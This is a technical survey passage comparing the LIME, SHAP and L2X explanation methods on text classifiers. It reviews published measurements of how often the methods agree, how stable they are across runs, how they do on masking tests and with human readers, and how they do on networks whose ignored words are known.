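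One of the Yelp reviews praises a burrito restaurant. For the recurrent network, LIME's top ten words and the ten with the most attention have five in common: "always", "fresh", "ingredients", "quick" and "favorite". For BERT, the two lists share only "enough". LIME's list for BERT includes "fresh" and "favorite", while the attention list includes a full stop, "me" and "i".

Lai and colleagues also expected the explainers to agree on the one or two most important words, even if they differed on the rest, but similarity mostly rose with k on SST and rose or stayed level on Yelp. Chance explains part of the rise on SST, where the expected Jaccard similarity of two random lists rises from 0.05 for one word to about 0.15 for five. But if the explainers reliably agreed on the top word, similarity should have been high at k = 1.

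Longer reviews usually had less overlap, and this relationship became stronger as k grew. Some of this is chance, because random lists from a longer text share fewer words. For some classifiers, however, LIME and SHAP overlapped slightly more on longer texts. The earlier suggestion that redundant praise makes explainers diverge on long reviews is therefore plausible but not established for LIME and SHAP.

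### Whole rankings on a recurrent network and a transformer

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, measured Kendall's tau on IMDb and SST-2. They trained DistilBERT and a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions) three times each, with different random seeds. For each trained model, they explained 500 randomly chosen test reviews. LIME used 1,000 masked copies per review. To save time, they left out texts longer than 240 tokens, which removed about 22% of the IMDb reviews.

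| Pair | BiLSTM, IMDb | BiLSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Grad-SHAP | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| LIME and Deep-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

On IMDb, LIME and Grad-SHAP rank about 82% of word pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM, but only 55% for DistilBERT, where random ordering would give 50%. The two classifiers were about equally accurate, at 87% and 89%. A reader who saw only the BiLSTM results might conclude that the choice of explainer matters little.

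The two SHAP variants also barely correlate on DistilBERT, though both are meant to approximate Shapley values. A paper that reports "SHAP values" for a transformer without naming the procedure therefore omits important information. Even the closely related Grad-SHAP and Integrated Gradients fall from almost perfect agreement to about 0.5. Grad-SHAP randomly samples points between the baseline and the review, so part of this drop may be sampling noise.

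One likely reason for the difference between the networks is how much the words interact. If every word added a fixed amount to the score, all these methods would give nearly the same ranking. The BiLSTM may come close to this on sentiment. Neely and colleagues also tested it on comparing two sentences, where a word's importance depends on words in the other sentence, and found a tau of only 0.20 to 0.32 between LIME and Grad-SHAP.

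*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, averages tau over all five datasets, leaving out attention and pairs of closely related methods. The mean is 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Neely and colleagues conclude that the methods are not interchangeable, and that low agreement does not show that any of them is wrong.

### Similar highlights, unrelated rankings

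Token highlights from different methods can look similar even when the tau between them is near zero. In an example from Neely and colleagues, several methods produce similar-looking highlights for one SST-2 sentence classified by DistilBERT, and nearly all of them mark "technically" as important. The average tau between the methods is 0.01.

Tau weights every pair of words equally, and most pairs contain two words that hardly matter. If two explainers put the same ten words of a 200-word review at the top, in the same order, and rank the other 190 at random, their tau would be only about 0.10. If they agree on the top three words of a 20-word sentence, including their order, and rank the rest at random, their tau would be about 0.28.

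The DistilBERT figures of 0.09 and 0.24 for LIME and Grad-SHAP could therefore reflect either good agreement on the words a reader would see or a weak similarity spread over the whole ranking. Reporting overlap at k alongside tau would distinguish between the two.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared credit-risk explanations and found that SHAP and LIME mostly agreed on the top features but not on their order. They shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation (tau) for those eight was 0.43, too low to rule out chance with so few features. SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh.

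### News topics and phrases

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on a recurrent network that assigns news texts to topics. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they call severe disagreement. That fairly describes what users would see, but random rankings of 44 words would score only about 0.02.

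They also measured Spearman's rank correlation, which like tau runs from −1 to 1 but compares the ranks themselves. LIME's correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4. Topic words such as team names may behave differently from words of praise, so these figures are only a rough guide to sentiment classifiers.

Some disagreement may be trivial, since an explainer that selects "very" and another that selects "good" could be picking out the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues tested this on a DistilBERT model that decides whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They compared six explainers, including LIME and SHAP's partition explainer, first on single tokens and then on grammatical phrases. A phrase counted as selected if the explainer selected at least one of its tokens.

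Their agreement score runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical selections. The table converts it to Jaccard similarity.

| | Tokens | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all pairs of explainers | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| LIME and partition explainer | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Random selections, fixed k | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Shuffled weights, varying k | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Kamp and colleagues emphasise that average agreement exceeds that of random selections by more for phrases than for tokens. However, this baseline assumes four selected tokens per text, while the explainers selected varying numbers, often more than four. Their second baseline shuffles each explainer's weights within the text, which keeps the number of selected tokens realistic. Average agreement exceeds this baseline by about the same amount for phrases (0.06) as for tokens (0.07). Most of the apparent improvement from tokens to phrases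 therefore comes from phrases being easier to match by chance.

Measuring agreement by phrase can also be misleading for sentiment. If one explainer selects "not" in "not good" and another selects "good", they would count as agreeing, although they give a reader opposite impressions.

Kamp and colleagues found a Jaccard similarity of 0.56 between LIME and SHAP on tokens, by far the highest of any pair, so the two can agree well on a transformer. Neely and colleagues reported low taus for the same type of model, and the difference probably has several causes. The partition explainer masks tokens, as LIME does, whereas Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP work on the network's internals. Kamp and colleagues also compared only the top tokens and used a different task. The low taus alone therefore don't show that LIME disagrees with every version of SHAP on transformers.

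### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work rarely measures LIME against SHAP on sentiment, but several studies provide pieces of the picture.

*PLEX* compares its own explainer with LIME on emotion classifiers. The two explainers chose the same top word in nearly 80% of sentences. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three, then rose steadily as the lists grew longer. Lai and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find it, though the later rise is at least partly due to chance.

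*CALM* (2026) averages the SHAP and LIME weights of each word over a whole test set of stereotyped statements given to a language model. Words such as "terrorist", "criminals" and "sexist" score highly with both methods. Such averages can hide disagreement about individual texts, because the errors cancel if LIME overrates a word in one sentence and underrates it in another. Agreement on explanations of single predictions therefore has to be calculated for each text before averaging.

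On SST-2, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found moderate agreement between SHAP and gradient-based methods. The methods explained each prediction through 116 features inside a language model rather than through the words of the sentence, and the comparison did not include LIME.

Disagreement between methods can also affect the conclusions drawn from their results. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and a gradient-based method to rank explanations on 10,880 question-answering examples. The two methods ranked the same explanation first only about a fifth of the time.

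Lai, Neely, Krishna, Kamp and their colleagues all leave out L2X, as do these newer studies. The L2X overlap figures here therefore come from the published top-five lists for two beer reviews. There is no comparable average over a dataset for older networks or transformers.

### Comparing each explainer with itself

LIME and KernelSHAP mask words at random, so two runs of the same method can select different tokens. A researcher needs to know how large this variation is before attributing a difference in selections to the methods.

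*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) gives a simple formula for this, which it applies to LIME on images of documents. Run the explainer R times on the same input, and let ρ(a, b) be the Spearman correlation between runs a and b. Then

consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) · Σ ρ(a, b),

where the sum covers every pair of runs. Jaccard similarity can replace the correlation if only the top k words matter. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) shows what a thorough version looks like: 50 runs of each explainer on each of 50 inputs, with the same number of samples for LIME and SHAP and a random explainer for comparison. Its data are tables, but the design would suit reviews.

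A method's consistency across repeated runs roughly limits how well it can agree with another method. In ordinary correlation, if two sets of scores contain random noise and correlate with their own repeats at r₁ and r₂, noise limits the correlation between them to √(r₁ · r₂). If LIME's runs correlate with each other at 0.5 and SHAP gives the same weights every time, the correlation between LIME and SHAP could reach only about 0.71, even if both measured the same thing.

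LIME's stability depends on the text. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and recorded the top words. For one post, it chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For posts about Christianity and atheism, the chosen words could change from run to run. LIME may therefore be stable on a few examples but not across a whole dataset.

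The evidence on transformers is more worrying for LIME. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, explained each document five times and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. LIME scored 0.136. SHAP's partition explainer gave identical results on two of the three detectors, because it splits the text in a fixed way instead of sampling. If the formula for correlations holds approximately here, noise alone would keep LIME's correlation with a perfectly stable explainer below 0.4. Detecting machine-written text probably depends on many weak clues, so LIME may well be steadier on reviews with obvious praise or complaints.

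Schoenegger and colleagues also tested small changes to the input. They replaced one token with text from a language model, checked that the prediction stayed the same, and compared the weights of the unchanged words. SHAP's alpha stayed above 0.8, while LIME's was again low. LIME varied so much on identical documents that its low alpha here is only weak evidence of sensitivity to the edits.

An explanation can change because the explainer is unstable or because the model may treat the edited text differently. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the two causes for LIME and KernelSHAP, using convolutional, recurrent and BERT classifiers on IMDb and SST-2. Kendall's tau and the overlap of the top five words fell as they added more noise to the word vectors, but neither measure changed when they added noise to the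 classifier's output probabilities instead. They concluded that the model is the main source of unstable explanations.

The first result is a good reason to test small input changes, but the second does not show that the explainers are reliable. The paper's formula uses one noise value per class, not a new one for each masked copy. If every copy of a review received the same noise, its scores would all shift and stretch together, which would almost necessarily leave the ranking of the words unchanged. The test would then not measure the noise from random masking. That noise could be substantial, since the paper ran LIME with 200 copies on IMDb reviews of up to 250 words, and a regression on 200 scores cannot reliably estimate that many weights.

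LIME and KernelSHAP can be made more stable by increasing the number of perturbed copies until repeated runs give nearly the same token list, or by averaging the weights over several runs. The classifier should stay fixed throughout, because retraining it with another seed produces a different model, whose explanations may rightly differ.

L2X needs a different test because its randomness comes from training. A researcher would have to train several selectors for the same classifier and compare the tokens they select, allowing for reviews such as "Tastes good, refreshing", where different selections can both be right.

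## Testing selections by masking words and by asking readers

Two explainers can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also test each selection separately. Most of these tests use further masking. The researcher gives the classifier only the selected words, or the review without them, and checks whether its prediction changes. In other tests, people see the selected words and guess the classifier's prediction. In the main comparison on IMDb, LIME and L2X did almost equally well on both kinds of test, while SHAP did no better than guessing. SHAP has done much better in other studies.

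### Keeping the words or removing them

Let S be the selected words, x∖S the review without them, and f the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full review. The two masking tests then measure

keep-only change = f(x) − f(S)

removal change = f(x) − f(x∖S).

If a selection is good, the model's output should change little when only the selected words are kept and a lot when they are removed. Many papers call these changes sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which is confusing because a *low* sufficiency score is better. A simpler version of each test counts how often the predicted label stays the same. Chen and colleagues call this count post-hoc accuracy when only the selected words are kept.

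The toy model gives "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9. LIME and SHAP rank "good" and "nice" highest, while the minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good".

| Selected words | Score with only these words | Score without them |
|---|---|---|
| good, nice | 0.7 | 0 |
| very, good | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The sufficient subset does better when the other words disappear, and the pair from LIME and SHAP does better when the selected words disappear.

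The two pairs have only one word in common, but both keep the score above 0.5, so both pass the keep-only test if it checks only the label.

### Ten words from a film review

In a 2018 test on IMDb reviews, Chen and colleagues found that their convolutional classifier gave L2X's ten selected words the same label as the full review about 91% of the time. (Their table misprints the figure as "0.90.8", but they write "over 90%" in the text.) They also showed the ten words from each of 500 reviews to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They kept selected words together if they were adjacent in the review, so a phrase like "not good at all" stayed readable. The workers' averaged answers matched the classifier's label for 84.4% of reviews.

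This figure leaves out reviews that the workers judged neutral based on the selected words. Chen and colleagues compare it with the 83.3% that another study reported for people reading whole reviews, but leaving out the unclear cases makes the ten words look better. They did not run LIME or SHAP on IMDb.

Liang and colleagues ran both tests in 2020, using a convolutional classifier with the same design and an accuracy of 88.6%. Each explainer selected ten words, and the researchers masked words by replacing their vectors with zeros. They also asked 20 employees of the technology company Tencent to guess the sentiment of 500 reviews from the selected words, choosing at random if they could not tell.

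| | Label kept with only the ten words | Label kept without them | Readers matched the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.75% | 82.13% | 83.98% |
| L2X | 89.23% | 82.90% | 83.49% |
| SHAP | 50.17% | 99.16% | 53.22% |

Half of all IMDb reviews are positive, so a classifier that gave every ten-word text the same label would score about 50%. SHAP's selections scored no better, and removing the ten words it chose changed the label of fewer than 1% of reviews, so the classifier evidently made little use of those words.

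Liang and colleagues used KernelSHAP and tuned each method's settings with the strategy from its original paper. SHAP took about 0.04 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.03 for LIME. They do not report how many masked copies they used, what replaced the masked words when SHAP computed its weights, or whether they ranked words by signed or absolute weight, so the cause of SHAP's poor score remains unknown. However, SHAP outperformed LIME on images of handwritten 3s and 8s. The classifier kept its original label for 92.74% of images when given only the 25 pixels SHAP selected, compared with 80.37% for LIME's pixels.

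### SHAP on other classifiers

SHAP has done much better on transformers. El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, trained eight classifiers on IMDb and explained their predictions for 1,973 sentences from film reviews. They gave each classifier only the selected words and counted how often it predicted the correct label. At the lowest selection threshold, accuracy with SHAP's words was between 87% and 89% on the five transformers and between 69% and 77% on the other three classifiers.

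LIME's words gave higher accuracy than SHAP's in all eight comparisons. The gap was large on a convolutional network (88.35% against 69.08%), moderate on BERT (92.60% against 87.63%) and negligible on RoBERTa (88.34% against 88.25%).

These scores measure something slightly different from those of Liang and colleagues, because El Zini and colleagues compared predictions with the true sentiment instead of the classifier's original prediction. A selection that turned a wrong prediction into a right one would raise the score while misrepresenting the classifier. El Zini and colleagues conclude that LIME's words generally improve accuracy over the full text, but they describe their full-text accuracies as IMDb results, and classifying full reviews is a different test from classifying single sentences.

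In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) kept the 20% of tokens with the largest absolute weights and replaced the rest with BERT's mask token. They used the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well predictions on the masked text matched the classifier's original predictions.

| Tokens kept | SST-2 | IMDb |
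|---|---|---|
| SHAP's top 20% | 0.873 | 0.859 |
| Random 20% | 0.630 | 0.570 |

On SST-2 sentences of up to 15 tokens, SHAP scored 0.886, the same as exact Shapley values. SHAP clearly found tokens that mattered to these classifiers. The IMDb figure is still not directly comparable with the 50.17%, because 20% of an average review is about 46 words rather than ten, and the classifier and the masking also differ. Eggen and colleagues did not test LIME or L2X.

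On IMDb, the two masking tests favoured different explainers. One of the paper's new methods, which combines attention weights with gradients, had a larger average removal change than SHAP (0.236 against 0.178), but SHAP had the smaller keep-only change (0.179 against 0.208). A paper that reported only one of the tests could therefore rank either method first, depending on which test it used.

EvalxNLP, a toolkit by Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), includes versions of both tests and covers eight explainers, among them LIME and SHAP but not L2X.

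### Similar scores from different words

LIME and L2X were only half a percentage point apart in the keep-only test by Liang and colleagues, but this does not mean that they selected the same words. The removal scores show how much room there is for different selections. LIME's ten words alone preserved the label for 89.75% of reviews, and the rest of the review preserved it for 82.13%. Both must have done so for at least

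89.75 + 82.13 − 100 = 71.88%

of reviews. In all of these, two sets of words with nothing in common led to the same label. The corresponding minimum for L2X is 72.13%. Most reviews contain far more evidence than the classifier needs for a label, so many different selections can pass.

*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) lists the words that LIME and L2X selected from the same four IMDb reviews for a recurrent classifier with 85.4% accuracy.

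| Review | In both lists | Only LIME | Only L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film with Emma Thompson, "a pleasant surprise" | worth, great, enjoyed, checking, definitely, surprise | and, it, movie, thompson | pleasant, rented, emma |
| "the worst movie ever produced" | worst, tape | special, of, acting, match, the, prepared, enjoyment, to | watch, any, only, light, plot |
| The German film *Anatomie* | awful, seen, instead | can, non, the, really, speakers, into, annoying | accents, good, do, or, for, ?, ! |
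| The action film *Dragon Hunt* | great, best, awful | is, and, party, it, made, the, really | seen, tape, ridiculous, sporting, ! |

The lists share between two and six words, while random lists of ten words from texts this long would share one or two. The explainers mostly agree on the obvious words of praise or complaint and differ on the rest. L2X also used several places for repeats, listing "worst" and "great" three times each, while LIME listed every word once.

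Four reviews are a small sample, but Vo and colleagues also report figures for the whole test set. Stop words (common words such as "the") and punctuation made up 36.55% of LIME's selections and 12.89% of L2X's. In lists of ten, that is about 3.7 tokens against 1.3, so on average at least two of LIME's ten tokens must be missing from L2X's list.

L2X can achieve similar scores even when it selects different words. Vo and colleagues trained it to select five, ten or twenty words, and the classifier's label stayed the same for 83.42%, 84.80% and 84.14% of reviews, respectively. In a review of the dance show *Riverdance*, "amazing" was among the five words and the twenty, but not the ten.

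The difference between L2X and LIME is clearer in the change in the classifier's score than in how often the label is preserved. With ten words, L2X preserved the label for 84.80% of reviews and LIME for 79.00%. Keeping only L2X's words lowered the log-odds of the predicted label by 2.63 on average, compared with 5.74 for LIME's. However, on a hate-speech classifier that included a transformer layer, LIME preserved the label more often than L2X (80.56% to 75.32%).

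### Masked reviews are not normal reviews

Keeping ten words of a 400-word input means replacing the other 390 with zeros. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews was not trained on such texts, so its output can depend on arbitrary details of training, such as the random initial values of its weights. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that replacing tokens with zeros produces misleading explanations for this reason. The same objection applies to the masking tests.

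Kim and colleagues propose averaging over words that could fill the gap. The score without a word is then

Σ P(w | the other words) · f(x with w in the gap),

where the sum runs over all possible replacements w. This keeps the text natural when one word is missing. It is less suitable for a keep-only test on a long review, where hundreds of gaps would need filling and ten words would say little about what belongs in them.

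Another solution is to mask whole sentences. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) recommends this because removing single words makes a text less like the training data and creates more combinations than an explainer can explore. An average IMDb review has about eleven sentences, which allow 2,048 combinations, compared with about 10⁶⁹ for its 231 words. According to the paper, words are still reasonable for short texts such as tweets and are easier to take in at a glance, while sentences provide context.

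Selecting whole sentences is less precise than selecting individual words. When Chen and colleagues had L2X select one sentence per review for a recurrent classifier, that sentence reproduced the label for about 84% of reviews, and readers matched it for 77.4%. Both figures are lower than those for ten selected words on the convolutional classifier, even though the average IMDb sentence has about 22 words. Selecting a sentence also doesn't show which of its words mattered.

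A third solution is to retrain. Liang and colleagues trained new networks to predict the classifier's label from each explainer's ten words, so that the gaps were no longer unfamiliar. The new networks matched the label for 88.53% of reviews with LIME's words, 89.05% with L2X's and 50.24% with SHAP's. LIME and L2X swapped places, so their half-point difference means little. Unfamiliar gaps do not explain SHAP's low score, because even a network trained on its selections could not predict the label.

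Retraining also has a problem, because it tests what the words reveal rather than what the original classifier used. Liang and colleagues also tested their own explainer, which they trained to leave little useful evidence among the unselected words. When the ten selected words were removed, the original classifier kept its label for only 59.05% of reviews, but a retrained network recovered the label for 81.83%, so the remaining text still contained plenty of evidence. A retrained network can also learn a code hidden in the selection, as in the encoding examples. When Liang and colleagues switched off the part of their method meant to prevent this, the original classifier kept its label for 78.31% of reviews, while the retrained network recovered it for 99.33%.

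### Tests that resemble the explainers

LIME and SHAP calculate their weights from the classifier's scores on masked reviews, so a masking test partly checks whether the weights summarise those scores well. If the classifier responds oddly to masked words, the explanation and the test can contain the same error. For example, a removal test would confirm the large weight that SHAP gives "Tastes" in the smell model for beer reviews, although that model ignores the beer's taste.

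The keep-only test is even closer to L2X's training, which rewards selections from which L2X's predictor can recover the label. Chen, Liang, Vo and their colleagues all test L2X with the masking it was trained on, which replaces word vectors with zeros. LIME deletes words by default, so a test with zeros may put it at a disadvantage. Running each test once with deletion and once with zeros would show how much this matters.

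A program could also search directly for the ten words that score best on a masking test. Its selection would get the highest score by definition, whether or not the classifier had used those words to classify the full review. A high score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, though it is necessary for some purposes, such as finding a short text that gets the same label. Stronger evidence requires knowing independently which tokens a classifier ignored.

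### What readers' guesses measure

Readers use their own knowledge of the language, so given "awful" and "boring", they will guess "negative" whether or not the classifier relied on those words. Chen and colleagues state that their test assumes the key words convey an attitude to the film. An accurate explanation can therefore fail the test if the classifier relied on a word like "lacing". Liang and colleagues similarly note that they are explaining the model, not a human.

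The choice of reviews can strengthen this bias. Vo and colleagues showed 30 university students the selected words from 50 reviews, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Any list that conveyed the reviewer's opinion would do well on these reviews, even if it came from a program that never used the classifier. Misclassified reviews are a harder test, and developers need explanations for them most.

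The treatment of unclear lists can decide which explainer wins. The students in this study matched the label for 84.13% of reviews with LIME's words and 83.03% with L2X's, reversing the order of the masking test. These percentages exclude lists that the students judged neutral, which were 19.22% of LIME's and 12.22% of L2X's. Counting neutral answers as failures gives roughly

LIME: 84.13% × (1 − 0.1922) ≈ 68%

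L2X: 83.03% × (1 − 0.1222) ≈ 73%,

which puts L2X ahead again.

Words that convince people can also fail the masking tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied both tests to words that annotators had marked as important in six datasets. The words did not always score well, and their scores varied greatly between models and classes. The paper therefore proposes normalising the scores before comparing them. Without such a correction, almost any selection from a positive review will look sufficient if the classifier labels even a blank text positive.

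People also disagree about which words are important. El Zini and colleagues asked ten data scientists to mark the important words in 1,973 film-review sentences, with more than one person marking each sentence. In 934 sentences, no word was marked by everyone. Anchors, the LIME variant that returns rules, matched the human choices better than LIME or SHAP did, but its words gave the lowest accuracy in the keep-only test. Given only those words, BERT labeled 67.28% of sentences correctly.

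By contrast, the keep-only test and readers' guesses rank Liang and colleagues' nine explainers in the same order except for one swapped pair, a Kendall's tau of 0.94. Much of this agreement comes from large differences, such as the gap of more than 30 points between SHAP and LIME on both measures. With 500 reviews, the human test cannot reliably separate LIME from L2X, which were half a point apart.

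The correlation probably also depends on the classifier. If the classifier relies mostly on ordinary words of praise and complaint, the words that preserve its label will also let a reader guess that label. If it relies on a shortcut that readers do not recognise, the two scores should diverge, and an explanation that leaves out the shortcut will get the higher human score. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that where explanations have legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

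## Testing selections where the irrelevant tokens are known

A masking test cannot show which words a classifier ignored when it rated the original review. In 2019, Camburu and colleagues avoided this problem by testing LIME, SHAP and L2X on networks that predict a beer's rating from only a few words of the review. An explainer should rank the remaining words below the ones that mattered. Each explainer ranked an unused word first in 3% to 15% of reviews, depending on the explainer and the aspect of the beer. SHAP made the fewest mistakes overall.

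### Finding words that had no influence

Camburu and colleagues trained three networks on BeerAdvocate reviews, one each for appearance, aroma and palate, with ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. The networks use the two-part design of Lei and colleagues. The first part gives every token a probability, and only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5 go to the second part, which predicts the rating. Training uses only the reviewers' ratings, with no labels for which words to select. Two penalties favor selecting few words and keeping them together in a phrase.

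An unselected word can still influence the rating if the choice of selected words encodes it, which they call a handshake. In their example, a network selects only "very" from a review containing "very good" and returns 1. From a review containing "not good", it selects only "not" and returns 0.1. If "good" appears without "very" or "not", it selects "good" and returns 0.8. For any other review, it selects nothing and returns 0.5. "Good" affects the rating in the first three cases, but the network's second half receives the word only in the third.

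To filter out such reviews, Camburu and colleagues ran each network again on only the words its first half had selected. They kept a review only if the network selected all of those words again. The second half rates a review using only the selected words, so for the reviews they kept, removing all the unselected words at once does not change the rating. The handshake example fails this check because the network, given only "very", selects nothing and returns 0.5 instead of 1.

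The filter is stricter than it needs to be, because it also removes reviews where the second run only drops a "the" from the edge of a phrase. Camburu notes in the thesis version of the study that the two ratings were often very close even when the selections differed, so many of the discarded reviews may not have contained a handshake.

Some selected words may be filler that the network included to keep its selection in one piece. Camburu and colleagues therefore call a word w clearly relevant only if

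|r(S without w) − r(S)| ≥ 0.1.

They chose 0.1 because the reviewers' own ratings come in steps of that size. Reviews without any clearly relevant word also left the test.

| | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews removed because the selection changed | 15.9% | 72.0% | 39.2% |
| Share of the rest removed for lack of a clearly relevant word | 73.2% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Reviews left | 20,508 | 7,621 | 16,494 |
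| Selected tokens per review | 16.9 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Clearly relevant tokens per review | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Unselected tokens per review | 121 | 123 | 137 |

These percentages imply that only about 23% of the appearance reviews, 12% of the aroma reviews and 20% of the palate reviews passed both filters. In the reviews that passed, one or two words clearly changed the rating. The explainers might do better or worse on reviews where a network combines many weak clues.

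### The error rates

Camburu and colleagues used three measures of error:

- **Wrong first token:** the percentage of reviews where the explainer's top token is an unselected one.
- **Any misranking:** the percentage of reviews where at least one unselected token ranks above a clearly relevant one.
- **Misranked tokens:** the average number of unselected tokens that rank above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant token.

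Selected words that fall short of the 0.1 threshold never count as errors, since they may matter in combination with others.

| Measure | Explainer | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first token | LIME | 4.24% | 14.79% | 2.92% |
| | SHAP | 4.74% | 4.24% | 2.65% |
| | L2X | 6.58% | 12.95% | 12.77% |
| Any misranking | LIME | 24.39% | 32.08% | 13.93% |
| | SHAP | 16.81% | 13.53% | 9.20% |
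| | L2X | 28.85% | 31.61% | 29.83% |
| Misranked tokens | LIME | 7.02 | 12.74 | 3.48 |
| | SHAP | 1.16 | 0.83 | 9.25 (probably a misprint) |
| | L2X | 3.54 | 4.41 | 3.70 |

The study has no random baseline, but the average token counts provide a rough one. A random ranking would put an unselected token first in about 88% of appearance reviews, 92% of aroma reviews and 94% of palate reviews. Even LIME's 14.79% on aroma is far below the random rate, so all three explainers clearly respond to what the networks use. Still, LIME ranked an unselected token first in about one aroma review out of seven.

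The paper and the thesis print identical error rates, including an average of 9.25 misranked tokens per review for SHAP on palate, which is inconsistent with the other figures. If only 9.20% of reviews had any misranked tokens, those reviews would need about 100 each on average to produce that figure. The standard deviation would then be at least 29, but the printed value is 9.70. If the percentage and the standard deviation are correct, the average is at most about 3.1, the lowest of the three explainers. Camburu and colleagues treat the 9.25 as correct in their discussion. Without it, SHAP does worse than another explainer only on the first token for appearance, where LIME was half a percentage point better.

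LIME made fewer misrankings than L2X on appearance and palate, but its misrankings were more severe. Dividing the third measure by the second gives the average number of misranked tokens in the reviews that had any. This average is 25 to 40 for LIME, depending on the aspect, 12 to 14 for L2X, and 6 or 7 for SHAP on appearance and aroma. This may be because LIME gives many irrelevant words small weights that are mostly sampling noise. If a relevant word also gets a weight near zero, it can rank anywhere among a hundred or more irrelevant ones.

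Each aspect has thousands of reviews, so chance differences between reviews should matter little, but a second L2X selector trained on the same network might have had noticeably different error rates.

### Was k too large for L2X?

SHAP did better than L2X on every measure except the doubtful palate average, and LIME did better than L2X on five of the nine. Yet L2X should have had an advantage, because the test checks for words that mattered in the review as it stands, and L2X is the only one of the three explainers that aims to find them.

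Camburu and colleagues suspect that a major reason is L2X's need for a fixed k. They set k to the average number of words human annotators highlighted for each aspect, which was 23 for appearance, 18 for aroma and 13 for palate. They argue this is a realistic test because a user does not normally know how many words a model relied on. The networks themselves selected about 17, 11 and 9 tokens on average, so L2X had to select 36% to 61% more. It also had to select the same number for every review, although the networks' selections varied in length.

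A large k easily explains why L2X's list contains irrelevant words, but less obviously why an irrelevant word is at the top. However, L2X's training rewards the selection as a whole and not the order within it, so a test based on rankings may disadvantage L2X more than one that checks only whether the relevant words are among the k. The simplest way to test the study's explanation would be to retrain L2X with k set to 17, 11 and 9, which neither version of the study does.

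Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with the idea that L2X does better when the number of relevant features is known. They compared the median rank that each explainer gave the relevant features in artificial data. L2X beat all the other methods, including LIME and SHAP, on two of the four datasets. But the samples were short lists of numbers and the classifier was a small network of dense layers, so the tests differed in many other ways too.

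### "Gorgeous", "mouthfeel" and "lacing"

The palate review mentioned earlier shows what a serious error looks like. The network selected only the word "gorgeous", leaving every other token unselected, including "mouthfeel" and "lacing". When the network was given "gorgeous" alone, it selected the word again and returned the same rating. Removing the word changed the rating by at least 0.1.

LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" as the top two words. According to Camburu, LIME gave "gorgeous" almost no weight. L2X's top words in the 2019 paper were "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing". "Gorgeous" was not among its first 13, so L2X left it out of its selection. The review counts as an error for all three explainers on the first two measures.

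In the thesis, L2X's top tokens for the same review are "mouthfeel", "lacing", "and" and a comma. Different training runs could produce such a change, but neither version explains it. The 2019 paper warned about plausible mistakes, whereas Camburu concludes from the new list that seeing "and" and a comma could make people distrust the network, even though it had relied on an informative word.

A reader might also doubt the network, since "gorgeous" describes a beer's looks more naturally than its palate. That doubt would be about the network's actual behaviour, and none of the three explanations would have given the reader reason for it.

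### When a marked error is not an error

The test assumes that a word the network didn't select should get no weight. That is reasonable for a pointwise explanation but not for the neighbourhood explanations of LIME and SHAP, because the network selects words again for each masked copy. As with "laces" in the appearance review, the palate network may rely on "mouthfeel" when "gorgeous" is missing. LIME and SHAP would then be right to give "mouthfeel" some weight, but the test would still penalise them if they ranked it first.

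The toy film-review model shows that even exact Shapley values can fail. Suppose a network follows the same rules and selects "very" and "good" from "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good". The review passes the filter, and both words are clearly relevant. The Shapley values rank "good" first, so there is no error on the first measure. But they rank "nice" above "very", which counts as an error on the other two measures, even though SHAP would have calculated exactly what it is meant to.

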